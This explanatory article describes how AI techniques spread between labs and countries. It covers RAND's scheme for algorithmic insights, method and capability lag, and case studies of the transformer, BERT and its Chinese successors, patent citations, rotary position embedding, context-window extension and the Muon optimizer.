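# How algorithmic ideas in AI spread between labs and countries

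## What an algorithmic insight is and how its spread is measured

Building an advanced AI model takes computer chips, data and techniques. A company has to pay for its chips and gather much of its data itself, but it often gets techniques from others. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017, and Google's competitors in the United States and China have built on it since. Other techniques began as trade secrets, but rivals developed their own versions. How quickly techniques spread affects how long a company or country can stay ahead in AI, and how much a lab gains by keeping its research secret.

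A *frontier lab* is a developer whose models are among the most capable at the time. A *follower* is a developer trying to match what a frontier lab has already done. A company can be both if it is ahead on one method and behind on another.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organization RAND, cites an estimate that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, the computation needed halves six times in four years, so a lab using four-year-old methods would need 64 times as much as an up-to-date rival to get the same result.

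### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them, and they store what the model has learned. Developers choose a design and feed the network text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake.

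Some algorithmic insights concern a model's design, or architecture. Many earlier language networks processed text one word at a time, so each word had to wait for the one before it. The transformer instead uses an attention mechanism, which calculates how much the other words in view matter to each word, and during training it does this for all the words at once. This design suits chips that run many calculations in parallel, so labs could make their models much larger. Another architectural insight is mixture-of-experts (MoE), which saves computation by passing each piece of text through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

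The next step is pretraining, in which the network processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict what follows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes runs that last weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Labs measure the size of a run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of text, so a lab with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Ben Cottier, writing the same year in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, estimated that this finding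 cuts the compute needed for a model as good as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, to about a third. This factor of three is the finding's *compute-efficiency gain*.

A freshly pretrained network continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns it into a useful assistant. Developers train it further on chosen examples, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an insight that made chatbots far more usable, bases the reward on people's preferences. For mathematics and code, the reward can instead come from automatically checking the answer. Labs use this method to train *reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer. Developers can also train one model on the outputs of another, which is called distillation.

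In the final stage, the model answers questions. The computation it uses to do this is called *test-time compute*, and insights at this stage make answers better or cheaper to produce. In speculative decoding, for example, a small, fast model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them, which takes less time than having the large model write every word. The stages overlap. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list mixture-of-experts among the training insights in one chapter and among the deployment insights in another, and both placements can be defended.

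### RAND's definition and six characteristics

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques and design know-how that make AI systems materially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy. The term covers both the concept and the code that implements it. It excludes chips, raw data, finished models and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into its own implementation. Excluding public knowledge suits a RAND report that advises labs on guarding secrets, but it is less suited to studying spread, since many of the ideas that spread furthest did so through published papers, including the transformer, the report's own standard example.

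An algorithmic insight is useful in a different way from a finished model. Someone who steals a model's weights can run that model the same day, whereas an insight can improve every model they train from then on, if they have the chips, data and engineers to apply it. A model's weights can also reveal some of the techniques used to make it, so a developer that releases an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download, discloses part of its design.

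The RAND scheme distinguishes insights by six characteristics, four of which affect how hard an insight is to keep secret. One of the four is size. A small insight is that adding a phrase like "let's think step by step" to a question can change how some models work through it. That phrase is five words long, and anyone who hears it once knows it. A large insight is a lab's complete training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. That is too much to pass on in conversation, so a thief would need the files and would then have to make them work on different machines.

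Access is the number of people inside the lab who need the insight to do their jobs. A small research team can keep some insights to itself, but a technique used in every training run has to reach engineers and support staff too. Medium is where the insight is kept, which could be a design document, source code, a slide for the company's leadership, or only someone's memory. A training recipe is usually kept in several of these places, so securing the code does little to stop an engineer from explaining the recipe from memory. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. Anyone who used an early reasoning model could see that it worked through problems at length, but a technique that only makes training more stable may have no visible effect on the product.

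The other two characteristics concern how valuable an insight is to whoever gets it. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, tasks and kinds of hardware. Shelf life is how long it remains an advantage, which can end when a better technique comes along or another lab independently finds the same one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think this may take weeks for some innovations and years for others.

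The RAND report sees no strong correlation between an insight's value and its size. The attention mechanism, for example, is among the most important ideas in the field, yet it is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The report's scheme suggests that small insights that many people know and outsiders can see should spread fastest. But the scheme is based on a workshop with twenty experts and a targeted literature scan, and the report does not test it against how fast particular insights actually spread.

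### Four things a follower can learn

Saying that a rival "got" a method is vague, because it could have learned at least four different things, which save it very different amounts of work. In the case of training a reasoning model, the least a rival can learn is that a model that works at length before answering can solve problems its predecessors could not. A product launch or a published test score is enough to show this. A rival learns more if it gets the general idea of the training method, which is to reward the model when its final answer is correct. It can get that idea from a paper, a conference talk or a rumor.

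A working recipe is much longer. It includes the exact training procedure, the problems to train on, the rules for scoring an answer and the settings that keep the run from going wrong. It tends to spread as code, a detailed technical report or a stolen file. A follower with the recipe still needs the skill to carry it out on thousands of chips, some of which will fail during the run. Most of that skill is in people, so a follower has to hire them or learn from its own failed runs.

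These things can arrive years apart, and some may never arrive. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had not released the model, so competitors could not query it, but they now knew that such a score was possible. Such news can matter a lot. In Rethink Priorities' case studies, publicity about GPT-3's abilities ranked first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models. The top labs already had the engineers, data and computing power to build one, but they had not appreciated how useful it would be.

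Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the gap between idea and recipe with an invented example. A researcher who selects training data at a secretive lab needs to know how the lab's training recipe responds to different kinds of text. Her colleagues send her a summary of this without the recipe. She can do her job with the summary, but neither she nor a spy reading her mail could rebuild the recipe from it.

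### Routes from one lab to another

Cottier's study sorted the spread of GPT-3-like models into four classes. It tracked "artifacts", which include models, code, datasets and algorithmic insights.

- Open publication: the authors make the artifact public, or agree to its release.
- Replication: a follower trains a model from scratch with the same architecture as an existing one, and its benchmark results come within 2% of the original's.
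- Incremental research: a follower makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets something as good or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups come up with the same idea or result independently.

Incremental research counts as spread, even though the follower ends up with something different from the original, because a lab able to improve on a method could very probably have copied it. In multiple discovery nothing passes between the labs, but the class is included as a check on the other three. If a second lab was about to find the method anyway, then publishing it changed less than it appears to have done. The classes also mix in practice. Cottier describes a "diffusion cascade", in which the release of datasets, software tools and smaller models makes it easier for others to build a large model whose own weights remain private.

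The list omits leaks by staff and espionage, which Cottier set aside because they did not seem to have played a part so far. That is weak evidence, because theft, unlike publication, is done in secret. A leak usually means that someone with legitimate access passes material on without permission, while theft covers hacking, spying and similar acts. Some legal routes also fit the list poorly. Researchers who change employers take along experience that was never an artifact, and competitors can learn from studying a product that is on sale.

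Distillation is a special case because a lab that trains on a stronger model's answers can acquire much of that model's ability without learning the method that produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 such answers.

### Method lag and capability lag

For that reason, a single figure for a follower's lag can be misleading. *Method lag* is the time from an idea's first appearance at one lab to a working version at another. *Capability lag* is the time a follower takes to match a leader's benchmark performance by any method. An invented timeline for two labs, A and B, shows how much the two lags can differ.

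| Month | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lab A gets a new training method to work and keeps it secret |
| 6 | Lab A releases a large model trained with the method, which scores 70% on a mathematics test |
| 10 | Lab B gets its own version of the method to work on a small model, which scores 50% |
| 20 | Lab B, with more chips, releases a large model that scores 70% |

The method lag is ten months. The capability lag is 14 months, from month 6 to month 20, and Lab B spent most of that time finding chips rather than ideas. If Lab B had also distilled Lab A's product and reached 70% in month 9, the capability lag would be three months, but the method lag would still be ten. An observer who looked only at test scores would conclude that Lab B had mastered the technique when it did not yet have a working version of its own.

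Method lag is the harder of the two to measure, because outsiders seldom know when it began. The lag in the table falls from ten months to four if it is counted from the day Lab A's product came out. Real labs also delay publishing their results. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 paper appeared four months later than it could have, and DeepMind's paper on its model Gopher nine months later. The end point is also debatable, because both a small demonstration and a full-scale product can count as a working version.

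Capability lag is easier to track because test scores are public, but the result depends on which test and score one picks. Epoch AI, a research organization, reports the lag between Chinese and American models in months, using its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. For open-weight models, it reports the gap with closed models in both months and index points. The gap in points can grow even when the gap in months stays the same. If the leader gains one point a month, a follower six months behind is six points behind. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower stays six months behind, the gap grows to twelve points.

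Researchers can also study spread without dating any one idea. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides gains in compute efficiency into a part that developers share and parts specific to one developer or one model. A larger developer-specific part means that the developer's methods have spread less.

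## Open papers and code: how the transformer and BERT reached other labs

Google's researchers published the transformer in June 2017 and BERT, a language model built from it, in October 2018. They released working code with both, and trained weights with BERT. By September 2019, Facebook and four groups in China had built on BERT. Google held back very little, so this case gives an idea of how short the method lag can be when a follower does not have to guess at the method.

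### How the transformer works

In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues designed the transformer for translation. Most of the best translation systems at the time were recurrent networks, which process a sentence word by word while keeping a running summary of it.

The transformer has no running summary. It represents each word, or piece of a word, as a vector (a list of 512 numbers in the standard model) and updates all the vectors together, layer by layer. Within each layer, attention works like this:

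1. The network multiplies each word's vector by three matrices of learned weights. This gives every word three new vectors, called its query, its key and its value.
2. To update a word, the network multiplies that word's query, number by number, with the key of each word in the sentence and adds up the results. The total, called a dot product, is a score for how relevant the other word is.
3. It divides each score by √d, where d is the length of the key vectors.
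4. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%.
5. The network multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results to get the attention output for the word it is updating.

In "the dog chased the ball until it burst", a trained network might give "ball" a high weight when updating the vector for "it", so that the vector includes information about the ball.

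With all the queries stacked into a matrix Q, the keys into K and the values into V, the whole calculation is:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

QKᵀ is a table of scores for every pair of words. Dividing by √d keeps these scores from getting too large. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d. In the standard model d is 64, so without the division a typical score would be about 8 in size, and softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one word. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that training then stalls, because small changes to the scores hardly change the output. Dividing by 8 reduces a typical score to about 1.

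Each layer runs eight of these calculations in parallel, so they can pick up different relationships between words. Attention on its own ignores word order, so the transformer adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each word's vector to mark the word's position.

A recurrent layer needs n consecutive steps to process a sentence of n words, but an attention layer needs a fixed number, and most of its computation is large matrix multiplications, which graphics chips (GPUs) do very quickly. Even a model that will write text one word at a time can be trained on every word of a sentence at once. During training, the network sets the scores for later words to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero, so each prediction uses only the words before it. The drawback is that the number of scores grows with the square of the text's length.

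The standard transformer trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat every published system at translating English into German. A larger version trained for three and a half days and scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. The previous best score was more than two points lower. The team released its code in tensor2tensor, a public software library.

### BERT's hidden words

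OpenAI was the first of Google's competitors to build something important with the transformer. In 2018 it trained its GPT model to predict the next word in ordinary text, then fine-tuned it by training it a little further on examples of each task.

GPT reads from left to right, so its representation of a word draws only on the words before it. This is a handicap in tasks such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, where the words that follow matter too. But a network that uses the words on both sides cannot learn by predicting the next word, because that word is already in its input. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) instead hid some of the words and trained the network to fill them in.

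BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the word pieces at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. It uses this mixture because the mask symbol never appears in real tasks, so a model trained only on masked text would be poorly prepared for them. BERT also learned to judge whether one passage followed another in the original document or came from somewhere else. The training text was English Wikipedia and a collection of books, about 3.3 billion words in total.

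Google released BERT's code and trained models. Anyone could download a model, add one output layer and fine-tune it for a new task. Devlin and colleagues reported that every result in their paper took at most an hour to reproduce this way on a single Cloud TPU, a Google AI chip that customers can rent. Google also released a Chinese BERT, in a file dated 3 November 2018.

### What other labs added

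In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook set out to replicate BERT and found that Google had trained it far too little. They kept the architecture and the hidden-word task but used about ten times as much text, processed more of it at each training step, and chose new words to hide each time a passage came up. Their first full-size run took about a day on 1,024 GPUs.

They also dropped the task of judging whether two passages belonged together. Google had reported that BERT performed worse without it, but Facebook's version did as well or slightly better. Liu and colleagues suggested that Google might have removed the task but kept the paired text format designed for it. BERT's paper, code and weights were all public, but it still took another lab's experiments to find out which parts of the training method mattered.

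In China, the first step was to adapt BERT to the language. Google's Chinese model hid single characters, but many Chinese words have two or more, and a model can often guess a missing character from its neighbors, just as it can guess "Potter" after "Harry" in English. Baidu's *ERNIE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) hid whole phrases and names instead. It beat BERT on five Chinese tasks, though usually by only a point or two. It was also trained on more varied text, including news and forum posts from Baidu's own sites. When Baidu used a tenth of its data, hiding phrases and names raised accuracy from 76.8% to 77.6% on a test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Using all the data raised it to 78.4%, so the extra text helped as much as the change in what was hidden.

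The Harbin Institute of Technology and the speech-technology company iFLYTEK relied on Google the most. Google had already released an English BERT trained by hiding whole words. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Pre-Training with Whole Word Masking for Chinese BERT*, did the same for Chinese using Google's masking code. They started from Google's Chinese weights, trained on Google's chips and thanked a Google research program for support. On one reading-comprehension test, the average share of exactly correct answers rose from 68.7% to 69.1%.

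Baidu went further with its second model, *ERNIE 2.0* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019), which was trained on seven tasks introduced in stages. One task was to put shuffled passages back in order. Another used search logs, which few competitors had, to teach the model which page titles matched a query. Alibaba's *StructBERT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2019) shuffled some groups of three words and trained the model to restore their order. It also made BERT's sentence task harder, because BERT already got it right 97% to 98% of the time.

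Huawei's *NEZHA* (Wei, Ren and colleagues, 2019) mostly combined published techniques. It added to BERT whole-word masking, lower-precision arithmetic that sped up training by two to three times, and an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights) suited to very large batches of text. Huawei's own addition was a fixed formula for the distance between words, which replaced BERT's learned markers of absolute position.

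The table gives each model's lag behind the work it built on and its score on GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tests that many labs used to compare models.

| Date | Model | Developer | Lag in months | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, before BERT | GPT | OpenAI | At most 16, from the transformer | 72.8 |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 16, from the transformer | 80.5 |
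| April 2019 | ERNIE | Baidu | 6, from BERT | Chinese tests only |
| June 2019 | Whole-word Chinese BERT | Harbin and iFLYTEK | 8, from BERT | Chinese tests only |
| July 2019 | RoBERTa | Facebook | 9, from BERT | 88.5 (ensemble) |
| July 2019 | ERNIE 2.0 | Baidu | 9, from BERT | 83.6 |
| August 2019 | StructBERT | Alibaba | 10, from BERT; 1, from RoBERTa | 89.0 (ensemble) |
| September 2019 | NEZHA | Huawei | 11, from BERT | Chinese tests only |

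These lags are measured from one paper to the next, so they leave out the time Google had each method before publishing it and include the time followers spent writing up their results. For instance, Alibaba's model was already on the GLUE leaderboard under the name ALICE on 25 July 2019.

### The contest on GLUE

On that day Facebook's RoBERTa was first with 88.5, just ahead of XLNet, another 2019 model, with 88.4. ALICE had 86.3. Facebook released RoBERTa's weights, and Alibaba continued training from them with its own word-order and sentence-order tasks. The resulting model scored 89.0 in August, the best of any published model at the time. Alibaba's training therefore added about half a point to RoBERTa's score. The best StructBERT result that Wang and colleagues reported without RoBERTa was 84.5.

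The scores are not quite comparable. RoBERTa's 88.5 and StructBERT's 89.0 come from ensembles, which combine the answers of several models, while BERT and ERNIE 2.0 were single models. Some of the gains also came from techniques specific to one test. WNLI, the smallest GLUE task, has 634 training examples and tests whether a model can identify what a pronoun refers to. BERT scored 65.1 on it, while Facebook scored 89.0 using a reformatted version of the data and a different training method. GLUE weights its nine tasks equally, so WNLI accounts for about 2.7 of the 8 points between BERT and RoBERTa.

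Google's original BERT had clearly fallen behind within nine months. Baidu beat it on WNLI and most of the other GLUE tasks with a single model of similar size.

### Why it took months and not years

Ideas spread between labs quickly partly because AI researchers post preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Google posted BERT in October 2018, and by the time it presented the paper at a conference the following June, Baidu had published its own model, ERNIE. In a September 2019 paper, Huawei compared its model with ERNIE 2.0, which Baidu had posted only that July.

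Followers could also reuse most of the software. Devlin and colleagues described their network as almost identical to the transformer in the tensor2tensor library. The Harbin and Huawei teams both prepared their training text with scripts from Google's BERT repository. Reuse was harder when labs used different software. Baidu released ERNIE only for PaddlePaddle, its own AI framework, so Cui and colleagues had to convert the weights to Google's TensorFlow before they could test it.

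The models were also small enough for many companies to train. Alibaba trained its large StructBERT in about seven days on 64 GPUs, and Huawei used 80 for its own model. A university group that could not afford this could still fine-tune someone else's weights. Later models needed far more computing power, so a published method was less useful on its own.

Language was not much of a barrier for the Chinese labs, which all wrote their papers in English and cited English-language research, some of it only weeks or months old.

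It is hard to tell how much each of these contributed, since they all arrived at the same time. The lags after BERT are shorter than the 16 months between the transformer and BERT, and the released weights probably helped. But the labs that followed also had less to invent. Baidu's first ERNIE mainly changed which words to hide, whereas OpenAI and Google had to work out how to turn a translation network into a general language model.

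### Google's patent

Google applied for a patent on the transformer, but this did not stop any of the labs in the table from using it. The US patent office granted the patent in October 2019, a month after Huawei's paper, and Google could not sue for infringement before then. A US patent also has no force in China, where Google would have needed a separate one.

Google's releases weakened the patent further. Google published tensor2tensor and BERT under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets people use the code and any of the contributor's patents that the code needs. Suing an American competitor that had written its own version would also have been risky, because large technology companies can countersue with their own patents. *AI Patents in the United States and China* (Fang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found IBM and Microsoft among the top holders of US patents in every AI category it ranked.

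### Did Google give away its lead?

Google's decision to publish BERT clearly helped its competitors on the GLUE language benchmark. Facebook's RoBERTa used BERT's architecture and its main training task, a combination Facebook would have had to find for itself if Google had not published it. Google's papers and code also saved Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei a great deal of work.

Google had also benefited from other people's openness. Vaswani and colleagues trace attention to a 2014 paper by the academic researchers Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio. The Google team then discovered that a network could rely on attention alone. OpenAI showed what the transformer could do after pretraining on ordinary text, and Google used that result in turn. Devlin and colleagues made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT so that they could compare the two, and the designs were nearly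 identical apart from the direction of attention. Facebook later replicated BERT at its own expense and found that the model needed more training and could do without one of its two pretraining tasks.

Keeping the transformer secret might not have kept Google ahead for long, either. Other researchers were also trying to avoid processing text word by word, and a 2017 design from Facebook, ConvS2S, did so. It scored 25.2 on English-to-German translation, against 27.3 for the standard transformer, and used about three times as much training compute.

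Openness plausibly helped Google attract talent, since researchers build their reputations on publications and a lab that forbids them is a less attractive employer. The evidence here is thin, however. Aidan Gomez, one of the transformer paper's eight authors, was from the University of Toronto and did the work at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Someone planning an academic career might have avoided a secretive lab, but a single case cannot show how many people Google would have lost. Competitors can also use a famous paper to identify people to hire.

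Releasing papers and code openly seems to have been a reasonable trade for Google from 2017 to 2019. Google could use other labs' improvements within months, and first place on a language benchmark was not worth much money. The trade became worse once language models were major products and it was clear how much the transformer gained from scale. Google DeepMind later limited what its researchers could publish.

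### Citations between the United States and China

The spread of BERT is unusually well documented. Researchers count citations and mentions across many patents and papers to see whether ideas flow between the two countries more generally.

Fang and colleagues trained a language model to identify AI patents among about 7.7 million patents granted in the United States from 1976 to 2023 and 5.4 million granted in China from 2010 to 2023. It identified 876,668 in the United States and 651,630 in China. On patents that people had labeled, 97% of those the model marked as AI were about AI, and it found 91% of all the AI patents.

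They then compared how often patents cite foreign and domestic work, dividing the citations to each country's patents by the number of patents available to cite. This adjusts for the rapid growth in Chinese patents, which would otherwise distort the comparison. Suppose Chinese AI patents made two citations for every 1,000 earlier US patents and four for every 1,000 earlier Chinese ones. The ratio would be 0.5, meaning the inventors drew on US patents half as heavily as on Chinese ones. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

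This ratio has risen in both directions since about 2005, so the two countries' patents showed no sign of decoupling up to 2023. But Chinese AI patents cite US patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while US AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other US patents do. This imbalance is greatest in fields that depend on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

This patent evidence fits the BERT story, in which Chinese labs learned a lot from American ones, but it is indirect. A "US patent" here is any patent granted by the US patent office, and foreign companies such as Samsung and Canon are among the leading holders. Patent examiners add some citations themselves, so a citation does not always mean the inventor had read the earlier patent. Very little of what happened with BERT would appear in patent citations, because the labs learned from papers and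 code.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) studied a later period, when ideas and models were also flowing out of China, in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers on the preprint server arXiv for five open-weight model families: the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek, and the Western models LLaMA, Mistral and Gemma. They assigned each paper to the country with the most authors on it. American and Chinese researchers mentioned the Chinese models at broadly similar rates.

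Company researchers also mentioned models from both the United States and China. Jin and colleagues tracked 46 corporate groups, 35 American and 11 Chinese, and found only a modest preference for models from their own country.

In the full text of US patents and applications, by contrast, the team found many references to LLaMA, ChatGPT and Claude but almost none to Qwen or DeepSeek. They think legal review, compliance rules and worries about how a Chinese model would look to customers or regulators discourage companies from naming one. If so, American companies use these models more than patents suggest.

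Timing could explain part of the gap. The US patent office normally keeps an application confidential for 18 months, and DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, came out only in January 2025. Most applications that drew on it would still have been confidential when the study appeared. ChatGPT had been available since 2022, so applications that drew on it had had much more time to become public.

The paper counts have a different weakness. They show that researchers know about a model, and often that they used it, but not that they learned a method from it. A paper that only tests Qwen on a new benchmark counts the same as one that adopts a training technique from Qwen's developers.

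## Blogs, forums and shared code

Google announced the transformer and BERT in formal papers. Other methods have reached rival labs through a personal blog, a Reddit post or a public contest, while the paper came later or played a smaller part. Su Jianlin, a Chinese mathematics graduate, explained a method called rotary position embedding on a blog in March 2021, and within two years both Google and Meta had built it into major language models.

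### Encoding word order by rotation

The original transformer's sine and cosine pattern marks each word's absolute position, such as 5th or 105th. Grammar depends more on the distance between words, which stays the same when a sentence moves from the top of a page to the bottom. Su wanted to mark absolute positions in a way that made attention scores depend only on distance.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) does this by rotating the queries and keys, the vectors that attention multiplies together to get its scores. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, which makes it an arrow on a flat page. RoPE turns the arrow by a fixed angle for every position in the text. If the angle is 10°, a word at position 3 turns by 30° and a word at position 5 by 50°. The dot product of two arrows depends only on their lengths and the angle between them. Turning them leaves the lengths alone and changes the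 angle between them by 20°. If both words move 100 places further on, they turn by 1,030° and 1,050°. The difference is still 20°, so the score is the same. With Rₘ for the rotation at position m, the rule is:

(Rₘq) · (Rₙk) = q · (Rₙ₋ₘk)

Real queries and keys are longer, so RoPE splits them into pairs of numbers and turns each pair at a different speed. In a vector of d numbers, pair i (counting from 0) turns by 10000^(−2i/d) radians per position. Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57°, which clearly separates neighboring words. In a vector of 128 numbers, the slowest pair takes about 54,000 positions to complete a turn, so it can separate words that are far apart. Su took these speeds from the transformer's sine and cosine pattern. When Su let the network learn its own speeds, they hardly changed.

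### From a Chinese blog to Google and Meta

Su published the derivation, code and a trained model on 23 March 2021 in *Transformer Upgrade Path* (Su, 2021), a Chinese-language blog post. Its evidence was modest. On a Chinese test of matching long legal cases, rotation raised accuracy from 68.1% to 68.3%, and to 69.8% when the model was given twice as much of each document.

A preprint, *RoFormer* (Su, Lu and colleagues, 2021), followed in April. The team ran all its experiments on two cloud servers at Zhuiyi Technology, a company in Shenzhen. In the October version of the paper, RoPE raised the transformer's English-to-German translation score from 27.3 to 27.5, and the rotary model did worse than BERT on three of six GLUE tasks. These results alone would have given a large lab little reason to change its design.

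EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat platform Discord who wanted to build an open version of GPT-3. On 20 April 2021, four weeks after Su's post, it published *Rotary Embeddings*, an English blog post meant to bring RoPE to researchers outside China. *Rotary Embeddings* cited Su's Chinese posts directly, and the group had already added RoPE to four public code repositories.

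They had also tested it on models like GPT-3. In a model with 125 million weights, RoPE cut the loss, a measure of error in predicting unseen text, from 2.81 to 2.76. At 1.4 billion weights, the loss fell from 2.24 to 2.17, and the model learned about 30% faster than with GPT-3's own position markers. The faster learning outweighed the 1% to 3% that the rotations added to the running time, which made RoPE worthwhile for large training runs. Su's experiments on translation and legal cases could not have shown this.

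In June 2021 EleutherAI released GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights that uses RoPE. The method lag from Su's main post to a sizable working model was therefore under three months. Google provided the computing power, according to the *GPT-J 6B* model card. EleutherAI used RoPE again in its next large model because it had worked well in GPT-J, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022).

The leading companies adopted RoPE later. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists it as part of both PaLM, Google's 540-billion-weight model from 2022, and LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023. It is not clear whether Google's team first found the idea in Su's paper or in EleutherAI's code. Meta's source is easier to trace, because Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) named the inspiration for each change to the transformer in *LLaMA*. For RoPE they cited Su's paper but named "GPTNeo", an EleutherAI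 project, as the inspiration. EleutherAI had released its GPT-Neo models two days before Su's main post, and the models had been in storage for months before that, so Meta presumably meant the group's later code.

EleutherAI's code also influenced later implementations of RoPE. Su's version pairs each number in a vector with its neighbor, while the GPT-NeoX version pairs numbers from the first half with numbers from the second. Both work equally well, but a model must run with the same pairing it was trained with. *Unveiling the RoPE Implementations of Llama and DeepSeek*, a programmer's blog post, sorts open models' code into these two styles.

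Su wrote in Chinese, so readers abroad needed someone to explain the posts to them, whereas researchers at Baidu and Huawei wrote their BERT papers in English. Language is less of an obstacle now. For *Road to a Better Transformer*, a reader translated about 20 of Su's articles with a free Google model and had native Chinese speakers check the results.

### Stretching the context window

LLaMA's context window, the amount of text it could handle at a time, was 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). RoPE's formula gives a rotation for any position, which Su had presented as a strength, but models trained only on short texts do badly on longer ones. Position 5,000, for example, produces combinations of rotations that did not occur in their training.

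In 2023 a blogger known as kaiokendev found a simple remedy, scaling down the positions. To fit 8,192 tokens into a model trained on 2,048, the program divides every position by four. Token 8,000 then gets the rotation for position 2,000, and token 8,001 gets the one for position 2,000.25, which falls between two rotations used in training.

Meta's researchers were working on the same idea. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) extended the context windows of LLaMA models of several sizes to 32,768 tokens in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Positional Interpolation*. They heard about kaiokendev's post just before they released the paper, so they seem to have found the idea independently. Meta's contribution was mainly a more thorough test. The method needs fine-tuning on only a few billion tokens, compared with more than a trillion for LLaMA's original training.

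Squeezing has a cost, because it slows every pair of numbers equally, including the fast pairs that separate neighboring words. Within months, other people had worked on this in public, as EleutherAI recounted in a later post:

- A Reddit post proposed changing the number 10000 in RoPE's formula instead of the positions. For a fourfold extension and vectors of 128 numbers, it becomes about 40,900. The fastest pair then turns as before, and the slowest turns four times more slowly. This beat squeezing in models without fine-tuning but lost to it after fine-tuning.
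- Another Reddit post suggested adjusting the stretch to the current length of the text, so that short texts would not suffer.
- A pull request, a proposed change to shared code on GitHub, left the fast pairs alone, fully squeezed the slow ones and blended the two treatments in between.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) combined the pull request's method with a small change to the attention scores. For a fourfold extension, it multiplies each score by about 1.3, which shifts slightly more of the model's attention to the most relevant words. The paper appeared in September 2023, about six months after LLaMA. The team also extended a model from the French company Mistral to 128,000 tokens, though they had to retune the formula first.

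*PoSE* (2023), a separate paper on long texts, compared squeezing, the first Reddit method and YaRN. The Reddit method's errors rose sharply at 16,000 tokens, while YaRN's kept falling as the window grew. Forum users had found a promising idea quickly, but finding where it failed took longer experiments.

Meta had made much of this possible by releasing LLaMA's weights to researchers, which OpenAI had not done with GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA runs on a single GPU, so someone without a lab could change a line of code and test whether the model still worked on long documents.

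### Muon and the speed contests

Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which indicates how changing each weight would affect the model's errors. AdamW, the usual optimizer, chooses a step size for each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once:

1. It adds the new gradient to a fading total of earlier ones, called the momentum.
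2. It scales this matrix, X, down to a standard size.
3. It replaces X with 3.4445X − 4.7750(XXᵀ)X + 2.0315(XXᵀ)²X, and does this five times.
4. It subtracts a small multiple of the result from the weights.

The third step evens out the update. Any matrix is a combination of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical update, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. Five rounds of the formula bring strengths of 1 and 0.01 both to about 0.7, so the model also learns from the weak directions. The formula uses only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly. Muon handles only the matrices in a network's hidden layers, so developers still need another optimizer for the remaining weights.

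Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and six collaborators described Muon in a 2024 blog post. It had already cut training times in public speed contests, in which people compete to train a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to the Muon package's description, it improved the record for matching the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 1.35. It also cut the time to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures to classify, from 3.3 seconds to 2.6 on one GPU.

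Inventors can easily make a new optimizer look good by comparing it with a badly tuned old one. A contest is a better test because the new optimizer has to beat a record that people tried hard to set, and others can rerun the winning code. But the models used here are tiny, and the gains may vanish in large ones.

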